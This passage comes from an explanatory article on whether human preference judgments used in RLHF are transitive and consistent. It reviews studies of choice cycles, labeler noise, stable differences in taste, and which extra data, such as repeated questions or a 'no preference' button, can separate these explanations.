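Birnbaum's main objection is that choice rates hide too much. Imagine that two people each judge three pairs (A or B, B or C, C or A) in 100 separate rounds, and look at the three answers in each round together:

| Answers in one round | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the ranking A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Fit the ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| Fit the ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
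| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| Reverse cycle: B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |
| **Rate of A over B** | 66% | 66% |
| **Rate of B over C** | 67% | 66% |
| **Rate of C over A** | 67% | 66% |

The two people have almost identical rates, and both sets of rates satisfy the triangle inequality. But the first person is consistent in every round, like Jim's adviser, and the second never is. They would look like the same labeler in an RLHF dataset that records only how often each response won.

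Birnbaum's other example shows how analyzing whole rounds could work. In 200 invented rounds, a person chooses A over B 79.5 percent of the time, B over C 60 percent and C over A 59.5 percent. The left side of the triangle inequality is 0.99, just low enough to satisfy the inequality. But 71 of the 200 rounds contain the full cycle, compared with the roughly 55 expected if the three answers in each round were independent.

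The true-and-error model, which assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed within a round and only the errors vary, fits these 200 rounds almost perfectly. It requires two true patterns, the cycle in 66 percent of rounds and the ranking A, C, B in the other 34 percent. Birnbaum found no combination of consistent rankings and errors that came close to fitting. An analysis of the rates alone would not have ruled out consistent preferences.

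However, a cycle within one round doesn't prove that preferences are cyclic, because the ranking might change between questions. Suppose Jim asks about A or B on one day, B or C on another and C or A on a third, with the days chosen at random. His adviser will complete the cycle with probability (2/3)³, or about 30 percent, which is the maximum for any mixture of rankings if the ranking is drawn independently for each question. If he asked all three questions on the same day, she would never produce a cycle. Labelers who judge three pairs in a row are more like the adviser on a single day, unless other tasks between the pairs change what they are looking for.

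Regenwetter and colleagues' test assumes that every answer is an independent draw. Birnbaum doubts this because of the signs of drifting preferences mentioned earlier. For 15 of the 18 participants, rounds that were closer together were also more alike, which would happen only 0.4 percent of the time if closer rounds were equally likely to be more or less alike. Someone whose feelings about long shots gradually changed could start with the ranking A, B, C, D, E and end with the reverse. Their choices would still satisfy the triangle inequality if the pairs were spread evenly over the experiment, but the test's p-values would be unreliable because the answers weren't independent.

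Regenwetter's group made two replies. The first was the practical objection that analyzing whole rounds takes far more data. In their companion article, they count 1,023 free parameters for five options if every pattern of answers has its own probability, but only 10 if the pairs are independent. In an experiment of realistic size, about a thousand of the possible patterns would never appear. The second reply was Cha and colleagues' defense of independence. They also argued that Birnbaum's later tests had unknown false-alarm rates.

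As the table above shows, Birnbaum is right about what choice rates can establish. But the two sides disagree much more about methods than about people. Like the other side, Birnbaum thinks there is very little evidence for the cycles Tversky reported. Only about 1 percent of the 327 people whose repeated choices fit the true-and-error model were estimated to have truly cyclic preferences over one set of three gambles. Of the 183 most consistent among them, 77 percent shared one ranking and 9 percent had the opposite one.

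Both accounts of the variation may also be right, but about different people. *Transitive in Our Preferences, But Transitive in Different Ways* (Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014) compared several models of transitive choice person by person and found that nearly everyone's choices were transitive, but no single model of why the choices varied was best for everyone. If labelers are similar, some will have one ranking and make mistakes while others switch between rankings, so any RLHF method that assumes one explanation for everyone will be wrong about some of them.

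### Evidence that some cycles are real

Later experiments have made a stronger case for true cycles, partly because they used better options. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries around the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely payoffs: A pays $2, $4 or $9, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7. All three pay $5 on average, but A has a 5 in 9 chance of paying more than B, as does B against C and C against A. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

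Butler and Pogrebna found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference over lotteries of this type, even after they considered explanations based on chance. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite Birnbaum's 2020 reanalysis, which produced the very high error estimates described earlier, as an argument that changing preferences and errors can explain the cycles. But Butler and Pogrebna replied to Birnbaum that the reanalysis generally supported their findings.

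Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use the time people take to choose to try to get past this impasse. People generally choose faster when their preference is stronger, so if cycles come from errors on close calls, they should usually involve some slow choices. The researchers looked at two existing experiments with repeated choices between lotteries and called a pair slow if someone's average time on it was above their own median.

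In one experiment, the average participant violated weak stochastic transitivity on 19.5 of 95 possible cycles, and all the choices were fast in 54 percent of those violations. In the other, the average was 47.2 violations out of 306 possible cycles, and all the choices were fast in 90 percent of them. If about half of the pairs were fast and speed were unrelated to cycles, all the choices would be fast in about 12.5 percent of three-choice cycles.

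Counting cycles makes these people's choices look more inconsistent than they were, because one unusual choice can complete many cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers the larger of any two whole numbers between 0 and 101, except that they prefer 0 over 101. That exception creates 100 cycles. But such exceptions don't explain why so many of the cycles contained only fast choices.

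The full method uses a stricter condition. It concludes that a person prefers x to y only if, for every time limit t,

P(chose x within time t) ≥ P(chose y within time t)

Let V be how strongly the person favors x at the moment of choosing, with negative values favoring y. The average of V can be written as

average of V = ∫ [P(V > s) − P(V < −s)] ds, for s from 0 to infinity

If stronger preferences always produce faster choices, P(V > s) is the chance of choosing x within some time limit, and P(V < −s) is the chance of choosing y within the same limit. The condition therefore implies that the bracket is never negative, so the average of V can't be negative either. This holds for any distribution of random errors that averages to zero.

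The method does more than count majorities, as the example of Jim's adviser shows. Suppose she decides faster when one place is much nearer than the other. On Wednesdays she is next to B, and A is the farthest place, so she picks B immediately. On Mondays and Fridays A is only one step ahead of B in her ranking, and she takes longer to pick it. She chooses A two thirds of the time, but her quickest choices are all for B, so we can't conclude from the method that she prefers A. The same is true of the other two pairs.

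Someone who gives each option a value at the moment of choosing can't have three average preferences that form a cycle. The differences in value between A and B, B and C, and C and A always add up to zero, even if the values change. If the method finds that the three averages do form a cycle, consistent values with errors can't explain the choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that a substantial share of the violations in both experiments were cycles of this kind. Most often, people accepted a series of small trades, such as a slightly lower prize for slightly better odds, and then reversed them all in one large trade. Tversky's students did something similar.

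The conclusion depends on speed meaning the same thing for both options. A labeler who habitually clicks the longer response would make fast choices that reflect habit more than strong preference. Reading time is a bigger obstacle, because people need far longer to compare two long AI responses than two gambles, however strong their preference. The method also requires the same person to judge each pair many times, with each choice timed, and ordinary preference datasets don't contain such data.

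### Testing for transitivity directly

Most of these studies assumed that choices were transitive and looked for evidence against it. If a test finds none, the choices may be transitive or there may be too few of them to tell. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption, or null hypothesis, that weak stochastic transitivity fails somewhere. Rejecting it therefore gives evidence that the condition holds. Toyoda names RLHF as one of the fields that use this kind of comparison data.

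The test measures how far the data are from the nearest cycle. For three options, take the observed rates of A over B, B over C and C over A. A cycle needs all three to be at least one half, or all three to be at most one half. Each rate x on the wrong side of one half adds a penalty, where n is the number of times people compared each pair:

penalty = 2n [x log(2x) + (1 − x) log(2(1 − x))]

The test adds up the penalties for each direction of the cycle and keeps the smaller total. With more than three options, it does this for every set of three and keeps the smallest total. A result above 4.23 confirms weak stochastic transitivity at the 5 percent level.

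For example, suppose people compare each pair 100 times and choose A over B, B over C and A over C 60 times each. A cycle from A to B to C and back to A would require changing only one rate, raising C over A from 40 percent to 50 percent, for a penalty of 4.03. The reverse cycle would require changing two rates, for a penalty of 8.05. The smaller penalty, 4.03, is slightly too low for the test to confirm transitivity. If people had chosen A over C 61 times, the smaller penalty would have been 4.88, which is high enough.

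The threshold of 4.23 doesn't rise with the number of options, because the test withholds confirmation if even one set of three is doubtful. In Toyoda's simulations with up to 15 options, the false-alarm rate stayed close to 5 percent in the hardest case. But the test needs the same number of independent comparisons for every pair. Fifteen responses form 105 pairs, so even 100 comparisons of each would take 10,500 labels, and Toyoda leaves datasets with missing pairs to future work. The test will rarely confirm transitivity for people who are indifferent among three responses. Their true rates are all one half, which satisfies the condition, but some rates very close to these violate it.

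Confirming weak stochastic transitivity wouldn't justify using the Bradley–Terry model, since Bob's adviser satisfies the condition but can't fit the model. It also wouldn't rule out cyclic preferences. Suppose someone ranks the responses A, B, C in 60 percent of rounds, and in the other 40 percent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Overall, they always choose A over B and B over C, and choose A over C 60 percent of the time. With enough data, Toyoda's test would confirm weak stochastic transitivity, but these choices violate the triangle inequality, because 1 + 1 − 0.6 is 1.4, which exceeds the limit of 1.

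## Do labelers differ from one another in stable ways?

Labelers agree with themselves more than with one another, possibly because they have different tastes. If so, those tastes should also affect their answers to new questions. For example, a labeler who prefers the shorter of two replies should tend to prefer the shorter reply in later pairs too.

### Finding groups from related questions

A latent-class model assumes that the population contains a few groups with different preferences, and that nobody knows in advance who belongs to which. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of choices about humanitarian aid, traces the approach to Kamakura and Russell (1989), among others. With two groups that each follow a Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a randomly chosen labeler picks A is

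P(A over B) = w₁ σ(r₁(A) − r₁(B)) + w₂ σ(r₂(A) − r₂(B))

where w₁ and w₂ are the groups' shares of the population, and r₁ and r₂ are their rewards.

Suppose half of the labelers like short replies and half like long ones. Each judges ten pairs containing one short and one long reply, and picks their favorite length 80 percent of the time. Every pair then splits about evenly, just as it would if everyone tossed a coin. But the labelers' individual records look very different:

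| One labeler's ten answers | Two groups | Everyone tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| At least eight for the same length | 68% | 11% |
| Five for each length | 3% | 25% |

The same records can also help identify which group each labeler belongs to. Each short reply a labeler picks multiplies the odds that they belong to the first group by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each long reply divides those odds by 4. For someone who picks the short reply eight times out of ten, the odds are 4⁶, or 4,096, to 1. Someone who picks five of each could belong to either group.

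In practice, the developer doesn't know the 80 percent figure or the sizes of the groups. The usual software starts with a guess, works out each labeler's odds of belonging to each group, uses those odds to re-estimate the groups' preferences, and repeats this until the estimates settle.

Stable differences between labelers can be detected without asking anyone the same question twice. In the example, two answers from one labeler favor the same length 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 50 percent for answers from two different labelers. This works only because the questions are related. If one pair differed in length and the next in humor, a labeler's first answer might not help predict the second.

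### Separate camps or a continuous spread

People may not fall into a few groups. A mixed logit model, also called a random-coefficients model, gives each person their own weights, drawn from a distribution across the population. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the idea to RLHF:

P(person i picks A over B) = σ(θᵢ · (φ(A) − φ(B)))

Here φ lists a response's features, such as its brevity and warmth, and θᵢ lists the weight person i gives each. If the weights on brevity follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, about 31 percent of people have a negative weight and prefer longer responses, other things being equal.

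A good fit isn't enough to show that labelers differ in stable ways. *MixDPO* (2026) cites McFadden and Train's proof that mixed logit, which lets preference weights vary, can approximate almost any model in which people choose the option with the highest randomly varying value. *MixDPO* draws a new strength of preference for each decision, and *MiCRo* (2025) assigns each comparison, not each labeler, to a group. Both models could therefore fit one person whose preferences keep changing. A test for stable differences between people has to use the same weights for all of a labeler's answers.

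Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, used a model to estimate a person's tastes from a few of their judgments, often 20, and predict their other judgments. The data came from ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people judged things such as faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. For the attractiveness of faces, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose from 0.590 using the population average to 0.622 using the person's estimated tastes. The gain for artworks was about three times as large.

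People who judged faces mostly valued the same qualities, but to different degrees. With artworks, 28 percent of raters had the opposite preference from the population as a whole between abstract and figurative work. These raters were at one end of a continuous range, not a separate group, and their share was much smaller when a different sample judged the same artworks. None of the datasets contained AI responses, but the results give reason not to assume that disagreement comes from two or three distinct groups.

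Labelers who value the same things can still disagree about a pair if they weight those things differently. Suppose response A is one point more accurate than B, and B is one point warmer. A labeler who gives accuracy a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of 1 prefers A, while one with the opposite weights prefers B.

### Dividing up the variation

Stable differences between labelers include differences in leniency as well as taste. Chew and colleagues separate these in their measurement framework, which for a numerical score comes to roughly this:

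score = item + leniency + taste + occasion

"Item" is what all labelers share, including any difficulty in judging the response. "Leniency" raises or lowers all of a labeler's scores. "Taste" is how that labeler's view of a particular item differs from other people's, and "occasion" changes each time the labeler gives a score.

Suppose labelers give response A an average score of 70 and response B an average of 60. A lenient labeler adds 10 to both, raising them to 80 and 70 without changing their order. This labeler also likes B's format and adds another 15 to B, so B wins by 85 to 80. On a distracted afternoon, the same labeler misses one of B's strengths and takes off 8, so A wins by 80 to 77. The labeler disagreed with the average ranking because of their taste in format, then reversed their own choice because they were distracted.

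If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores. Two people's scores for the same item have only the item part in common, while one person's two scores have everything in common except the occasion. Therefore:

correlation between people = item variance / total variance

correlation within a person = (item + leniency + taste variance) / total variance

We can apply this roughly to the students who compared translations for Kreutzer and colleagues by treating their alphas of 0.24 between people and 0.51 within a person as correlations. About 24 percent of the variation then comes from the items, 27 percent from lasting differences between the students, and 49 percent from the same student answering differently on different occasions. The study was small, but it suggests that both noise and stable differences matter.

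Chew and colleagues tested their framework on VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, the same annotators judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had given it.

The researchers first counted any departure from the consensus label as an error. Errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30) or rounds (0.22). They then counted an error only when annotators later rejected their own label. By that measure, the variation between annotators was 1.19, and there was almost none between items. This shows that some annotators rejected their own earlier answers much more often than others did, but not that the annotators had different stable views.

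A third analysis looked at how often each annotator accepted each of the others' labels:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Who was judging | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pair of labeler and judge | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better than one shared truth. But they had said that in such a task, labelers and labeler–judge pairs should account for much more variation than items do, and here they account for much less. The largest source of variation is how strict each judge was, which is closer to leniency than to taste. In four of the labeler–judge pairs, people judged their own work, and approving their own reasoning could account for some of the variance between pairs. With only four annotators, all these estimates are very uncertain.

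Differences in leniency can change ratings a great deal without affecting comparisons. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) adjusted a reward model's predictions for 1,394 participants in PRISM, a dataset of scored chatbot conversations, to account for how high and how spread out each person's scores were. The typical error fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. But the share of pairs the model ordered correctly stayed at 68.3 percent, because shifting or stretching all of one person's scores doesn't change their order. So a dataset of ratings can show large, stable differences between people who would all pick the same responses.

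### Why labelers disagree about AI responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the datasets MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators per pair). They called preferences "diverging" when annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs on which everyone declared a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who thought it was significantly better.

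The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
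| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| One response refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The percentages alone can't establish this, because mistakes can cause frequent disagreement when four people judge each pair. If all four prefer the same response but each independently picks the other by mistake 10 percent of the time, they will disagree on 34 percent of pairs. Strong preferences in opposite directions are harder to explain as mistakes, though misreading a response can also produce a strong preference.

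The list of causes has a similar weakness, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses rather than asking the annotators. Most pairs of responses differ somewhat in length, including pairs that people agree about, so a difference in length doesn't show that length caused a disagreement. The evidence would be more convincing if the annotators who chose the shorter response in one disagreement also tended to choose it in others, as in the latent-class example.

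Ordinary reward models mostly did not capture the disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores after combining the annotators' labels. It predicted an average gap between two responses of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when their preferences diverged, and 0.86 when most of them judged the responses tied.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, investigated whether disagreement depends mainly on the item, the labeler or the format of the task. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset in two formats at different times. In one format, the students rated each response from 1 to 5, and in the other, they chose between the two responses or declared no preference. The same two students judged each pair in both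 formats.

Few pairs were ambiguous in both formats. The researchers called a pair ambiguous if the two students' answers were at least three points apart. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous pairs was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the pairs. That is plausible, but with two students per pair, one careless answer can make a pair look ambiguous. Nobody repeated the same format, so we don't know how much higher the overlap would have been if the format had stayed the same.

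Students' preferences in one format matched their own preferences in the other 60 percent of the time (a kappa of 0.50 after correcting for chance), while two students using the comparison format agreed 59 percent of the time (a kappa of 0.40). The gap between the kappas suggests that individuals have stable views. The true gap is probably larger, because the change of format can only have made students look less consistent with themselves.

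### Predicting a labeler's answers to new questions

If labelers have stable tastes, knowing who is answering should help predict that person's new responses. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this on five datasets in which 2,614 people rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. The researchers trained a language model to predict each person's rating from the text alone, the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus the person's ID number.

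Giving the model each labeler's ID number improved its predictions on new texts far more than giving it their demographic details. The details helped mainly when a labeler's combination of traits was unique in the data and so identified them. They made almost no difference for labelers the model hadn't seen in training. The labelers in these data therefore differ in stable ways, but demographics predict those differences poorly. Because the labelers rated texts rather than comparing them, some of the gain from ID numbers may come from differences in how leniently they rate.

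Results for comparisons of AI responses are more modest. *SynthesizeMe!* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a language model predicted the choices of PRISM participants and real users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, with and without selected examples of the same user's earlier choices. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison, using data from 32 trained annotators who could prefer either response or answer "neutral." It compared examples from the annotator in question with examples from other annotators, so any gain had to come from knowing the person and not just from seeing more examples.

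| Data | Without the person's own examples | With them | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 56.7% | 62.0% | 5.3 |
| PRISM | 54.4% | 57.8% | 3.4 |
| Annotators judging helpfulness | 47.1% | 51.5% | 4.4 |
| Annotators judging harmlessness | 45.0% | 47.7% | 2.7 |

Guessing would be right half the time in the first two rows and a third of the time in the last two. The gains for Chatbot Arena and PRISM may be larger than on ordinary data, because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. The margin of error on each Chatbot Arena figure is about 4 points.

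Some of what carried over in the last two rows may reflect people's answering habits rather than their preferences among responses. Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who chose "neutral" more often in one tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.73). He and colleagues found that their method was not significantly better than always guessing an annotator's most frequent answer. When annotators departed from the majority, the method predicted their exact answer only 36 to 37 percent of the time, not much better than guessing. The language models were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might learn more from the same examples.

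*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports even less benefit for rankings. A model that treated everyone alike put 65.8 percent of pairs in the right order, and none of four ways of adding people's stated priorities detectably improved on this. Giving each person their own weights on the responses' features made predicted ratings slightly more accurate but didn't detectably improve the order. Unlike the adjustment in *PEBS*, personal weights could have changed the order, so the lack of a detectable improvement is some evidence that stable differences in taste were small or hard to learn from the available data.

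People's preferences also overlap a good deal. According to *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), general reward models choose the response that fits a particular user's needs 70 to 75 percent of the time without any information about the user, partly because most people want clear and useful answers.

### Shared values, different readings of the question

Labelers may want the same things from an AI system but interpret the instructions differently, as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive. A latent-class model will put these labelers in different groups, and knowing who is labeling will help predict the answers to new questions. Each labeler may also stick to one interpretation, so neither successful prediction nor high self-agreement can rule out differences in interpretation.

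The explanation fits some of the studies above quite well. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked for judgments of "quality" and deliberately did not define the word. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators might agree because they learned from the same guidelines or share a shortcut, such as looking for words that appear in both sentences. They add that the split could be between experts and novices.

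One way to test whether unclear wording causes disagreement is to define the criterion for a random half of the labelers and see whether they disagree less than the others. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend running a small pilot and asking whether clearer instructions could settle the disagreements. If they could, the wording caused at least some of the disagreement.

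But a strict definition can produce agreement that has little to do with what people think. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence whose coders agreed closely, but only by following rules that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Similarly, labelers who are told that "helpful" means "informative" may all pick the more informative reply, even if some would much rather receive the warmer one.

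A better test would be to ask each labeler three narrower questions about the same pair: which reply is more informative, which is more supportive, and which they would rather receive themselves. If two labelers disagreed about which reply was more "helpful" but agree on all three questions, they probably differed only over what the word means. If they agree about which reply is more informative and which is more supportive but would rather receive different ones, they value those qualities differently. If they disagree about which is more informative, one of them may know more about the subject or have read more carefully. Repeating the questions later would show whether the pattern is stable.

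*JudgeProfile* (2026) includes a small study in which seven people compared 23 pairs of AI responses, first overall and then on specific attributes. Agreement on individual pairs ranged from 40 to 100 percent for overall preferences and from 58 to 100 percent for attributes. This suggests that people can agree more about what responses are like than about which is better. But the researchers chose 21 of the pairs because AI judges disagreed about them, so we can't infer from the study how common this is. People's first answers may also have influenced their later ones.

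With more data, a statistical model can distinguish a strict labeler from one who reads a single criterion differently. *Rating the Raters* (2026) does this for AI models that rate hateful comments, by adding a term for each combination of rater and question. A rater who is harsher on every question is strict, while one who is unusually harsh or lenient on only one question may understand that question differently. Human labelers could also show this second pattern because they care more about the quality that question measures, so the model can identify the question on which a labeler differs but not the reason.

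Labelers may also consider both readings reasonable and choose one only because the form requires a single answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes the set of answers a rater would endorse from the one they give when forced to choose. If two labelers would each endorse both responses, their opposite votes don't show that they differ in values or interpretation.

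## Which data can tell the three readings apart?

Sixty anonymous votes for A and forty for B could come from labelers who made mistakes, had no preference, or belonged to opposing camps. Saravanan and colleagues work out how much such votes leave undetermined and which extra data would distinguish the three explanations. Developers would have to ask some labelers the same question twice and let some labelers report no preference.

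### Direction, persistent disagreement and non-binary responses

In this model, a labeler looking at a pair prefers A (scored +1), prefers B (−1) or prefers neither (0). A labeler's response may vary between occasions, but the odds of each response stay fixed. A labeler's average score over many occasions is m. Someone who always prefers A has an m of 1, someone who prefers A on 60 percent of occasions and B on the rest has an m of 0.2, and someone who never has a preference has an m of 0.

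Three quantities then describe the whole crowd:

μ (average direction) = the mean of m across labelers

τ (persistent disagreement) = the variance of m across labelers

α (non-binary share) = the share of responses that are "neither"

Noise has no symbol of its own. It is part of whatever variation within a labeler is left once τ and α are known.

On a forced choice, a labeler who prefers neither response tosses a fair coin, which favors neither side on average. The chance of a vote for A is therefore (1 + μ)/2, and a 60 percent share means that μ is 0.2. The votes depend on nothing else about the crowd, so they leave τ and α free to take any values within these limits:

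α ≤ 1 − |μ|

τ ≤ 1 − μ² − α

With μ at 0.2, the non-binary share could be anything from 0 to 0.8. The upper limit is 0.8 because A's 20-point lead has to come from people who prefer A. Persistent disagreement could be anything from 0 to 0.96 − α. Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within these limits is possible. So if two such crowds require different actions, any rule based on the votes alone will choose the wrong action for one of them at least half the time.

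### Solving the 60–40 example

Score each forced choice as +1 for A and −1 for B, and multiply two answers together. The product is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so the chance that they differ is half of 1 minus the average product. For two different labelers, the average product is μ². For one labeler asked twice it is m², which averages μ² + τ across the crowd. This gives:

disagreement between labelers = (1 − μ²)/2

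disagreement within a labeler = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

The difference between the two rates is τ/2, so doubling it gives the persistent disagreement. The non-binary share is simpler to find, because it is just the share of people who choose "no preference" when the form allows it. Here are the results for the three crowds from earlier:

| Crowd | τ | α | Two labelers disagree | One labeler reverses | Answers with a "no preference" button |
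|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 48% | 48% | 60% A, 40% B |
| 20 prefer A, 80 toss a coin | 0.16 | 0.8 | 48% | 40% | 20% A, 80% neither |
| 60 prefer A, 40 prefer B | 0.96 | 0 | 48% | 0% | 60% A, 40% B |

The button can't distinguish the identical labelers from the two firm camps. Repeats distinguish all three crowds, but only because we already know there are just three possibilities.

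Suppose instead that every labeler is usually indifferent. On each occasion, each has a 20 percent chance of preferring A and an 80 percent chance of having no preference and tossing a coin. Everyone then picks A 60 percent of the time and reverses 48 percent of the time, exactly like the identical labelers in the table. An evenly split pair is the most extreme case. If everyone has a definite preference that changes at random, each of the four possible combinations of two answers occurs 25 percent of the time. The same happens if nobody ever has a preference. Repeating the question can't distinguish these two crowds, however many people answer twice. With the "neither" button, though, the first crowd would split evenly between A and B, while the second would always choose "neither."

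The same problem affects the crowd with 40 percent reversals. Its 80 coin-tossers could be people whose preferences really alternate, so its non-binary share could be anything from 0 to 0.8. Coin-tossing can be ruled out only in the crowd that never reverses.

Asking people twice with the "neither" button available would also show whether indifference is spread evenly across labelers. If the same 80 percent of labelers always lack a preference, 80 percent will choose "neither" both times. If each labeler instead has an independent 80 percent chance of lacking a preference each time, 64 percent will (0.8 × 0.8).

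Knowing all three quantities still doesn't separate mistakes from preferences that vary at random, because both produce the same answers under this model. A single button doesn't separate ties from incomparability either, though Saravanan and colleagues show that two buttons would if people used them correctly.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation for repeats assumes that a labeler's two answers are independent given the labeler's odds. People who remember their first answer violate this assumption, which makes noise and indifference look like lasting differences between people. If half of a crowd of identical labelers remember and repeat their first answer, reversals fall from 48 to 24 percent, and the formula gives a persistent disagreement of 0.48.

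Real changes of mind instead lower the estimate of τ, because the model assumes each person's odds are stable. If five people in each of the two firm camps switch sides between rounds, 10 percent of the crowd reverses and the estimate drops from 0.96 to 0.76.

It is also a strong assumption that labelers without a preference choose as if flipping a fair coin. Suppose a third of labelers have no preference but pick A four times out of five because it is longer, and the rest divide evenly. A then gets 60 percent of the votes, even though equal numbers of labelers prefer A and B. If people without a preference pick A with probability λ, the votes measure μ + (2λ − 1)α instead of μ. When λ is unknown, forced choices don't even determine the average direction.

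Combining the two kinds of data can expose some of these failures. In the last example, A would lead by 20 points on forced choices but tie with B among people who had the button. In another case, 80 of 100 labelers have no preference, but 40 of them always click the longer response and 40 always click the shorter, while the other 20 prefer A. The forced choices would look like those of two groups with firm preferences, with no reversals and a τ of 0.96. Data from the button would give a non-binary share of 0.8. Those two numbers together violate the limit on τ, so at least one assumption must be wrong.

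These checks rely on people using the button honestly. Krosnick and colleagues found that "no opinion" options mostly attract people putting in little effort, which gives reason to doubt that they will. Adding a button could also change how people approach the question, and the two groups of labelers would then not be comparable.

### How many labels it takes

Saravanan and colleagues also calculate how much data would be enough. They imagine a developer who sets a cutoff for τ and another for α, then treats each pair according to which side of the cutoffs it falls on. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any pair's true values and the cutoffs, Q the number of pairs, and δ the acceptable chance of misclassifying any of them. These numbers of labels per pair are enough:

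people who answer twice: (32/Γ²) × log(6Q/δ)

anonymous forced choices: (128/Γ²) × log(6Q/δ)

answers with the button: (2/Γ²) × log(6Q/δ)

For a single pair with a Γ of 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of error, that means about 15,300 people answering twice, 61,300 forced choices and 960 answers with the button. No developer would collect that much data on one pair. But the bounds guarantee success in the worst case, and much less data is often enough. In the researchers' simulation of 360 pairs, the bounds would require about 20,200 repeats per pair, while the method reliably chose the right action with at most 64, alongside 512 ordinary labels.

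All of the experiments used synthetic data generated from the model used in the proofs. Their success confirms the algebra and shows that the estimates can work with modest samples, but it is not evidence that real labelers have stable odds, forget their earlier answers or choose between options with equal probability when indifferent.

An ordinary power calculation shows that a developer would need about 300 people to judge the pair twice to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 40 percent reversal rate from 48 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. If people instead fall into firm camps and never reverse their judgments, only a handful would be needed to recognize this.

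Developers could spread the repeated labels over a whole dataset instead of collecting hundreds for one pair. The relation between the two disagreement rates also holds for averages, so it can show how much persistent disagreement the dataset contains, but not which items it affects. In the German hate speech experiment, for instance, different people disagreed on 35.8 percent of labels and individuals reversed 25.5 percent of their own. Doubling the difference gives an average τ of about 0.21. By this estimate, only about 29 percent of the disagreement between people was persistent.

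### Choosing among three responses

Labelers can also reveal more by choosing among more responses. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses the mixed logit model, in which each person gives their own weights to a response's features. It shows that one anonymous comparison of two responses per person can't reveal the mixture of preferences in a population, even with infinitely many people.

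The proof uses a population in which half of the people have a reward gap of g between A and B, and the other half have a gap of −g. Since σ(g) + σ(−g) = 1, the votes split evenly whatever g is. People who are indifferent between A and B would produce the same split.

Adding a third option can distinguish split preferences from indifference. Suppose half of the labelers give a short, a medium and a long summary rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Every two-way comparison splits evenly. But when labelers pick their favorite of the three, the short and long summaries each get about 44 percent of the votes and the medium one gets 12 percent. Indifferent labelers would give each a third. A shared dislike of medium summaries could also produce the 44–12–44 split, but the medium summary would then also lose its two-way comparisons.

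The general result comes from Fox and colleagues (2012), and it requires several conditions:

- People choose among at least three responses, and their choices follow the logit rule.
- Their rewards are weighted sums of features that the developer already knows.
- The features vary freely over a range that includes zero.
- People's weights are independent of which responses they see.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages, such as its mean and variance, to determine it fully.

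Random assignment of prompts and responses can help with the independence condition. The requirement that features be known is harder to meet, because a neural reward model learns its own features, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave open the case of rewards that aren't weighted sums. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't establish how many three-way choices are enough.

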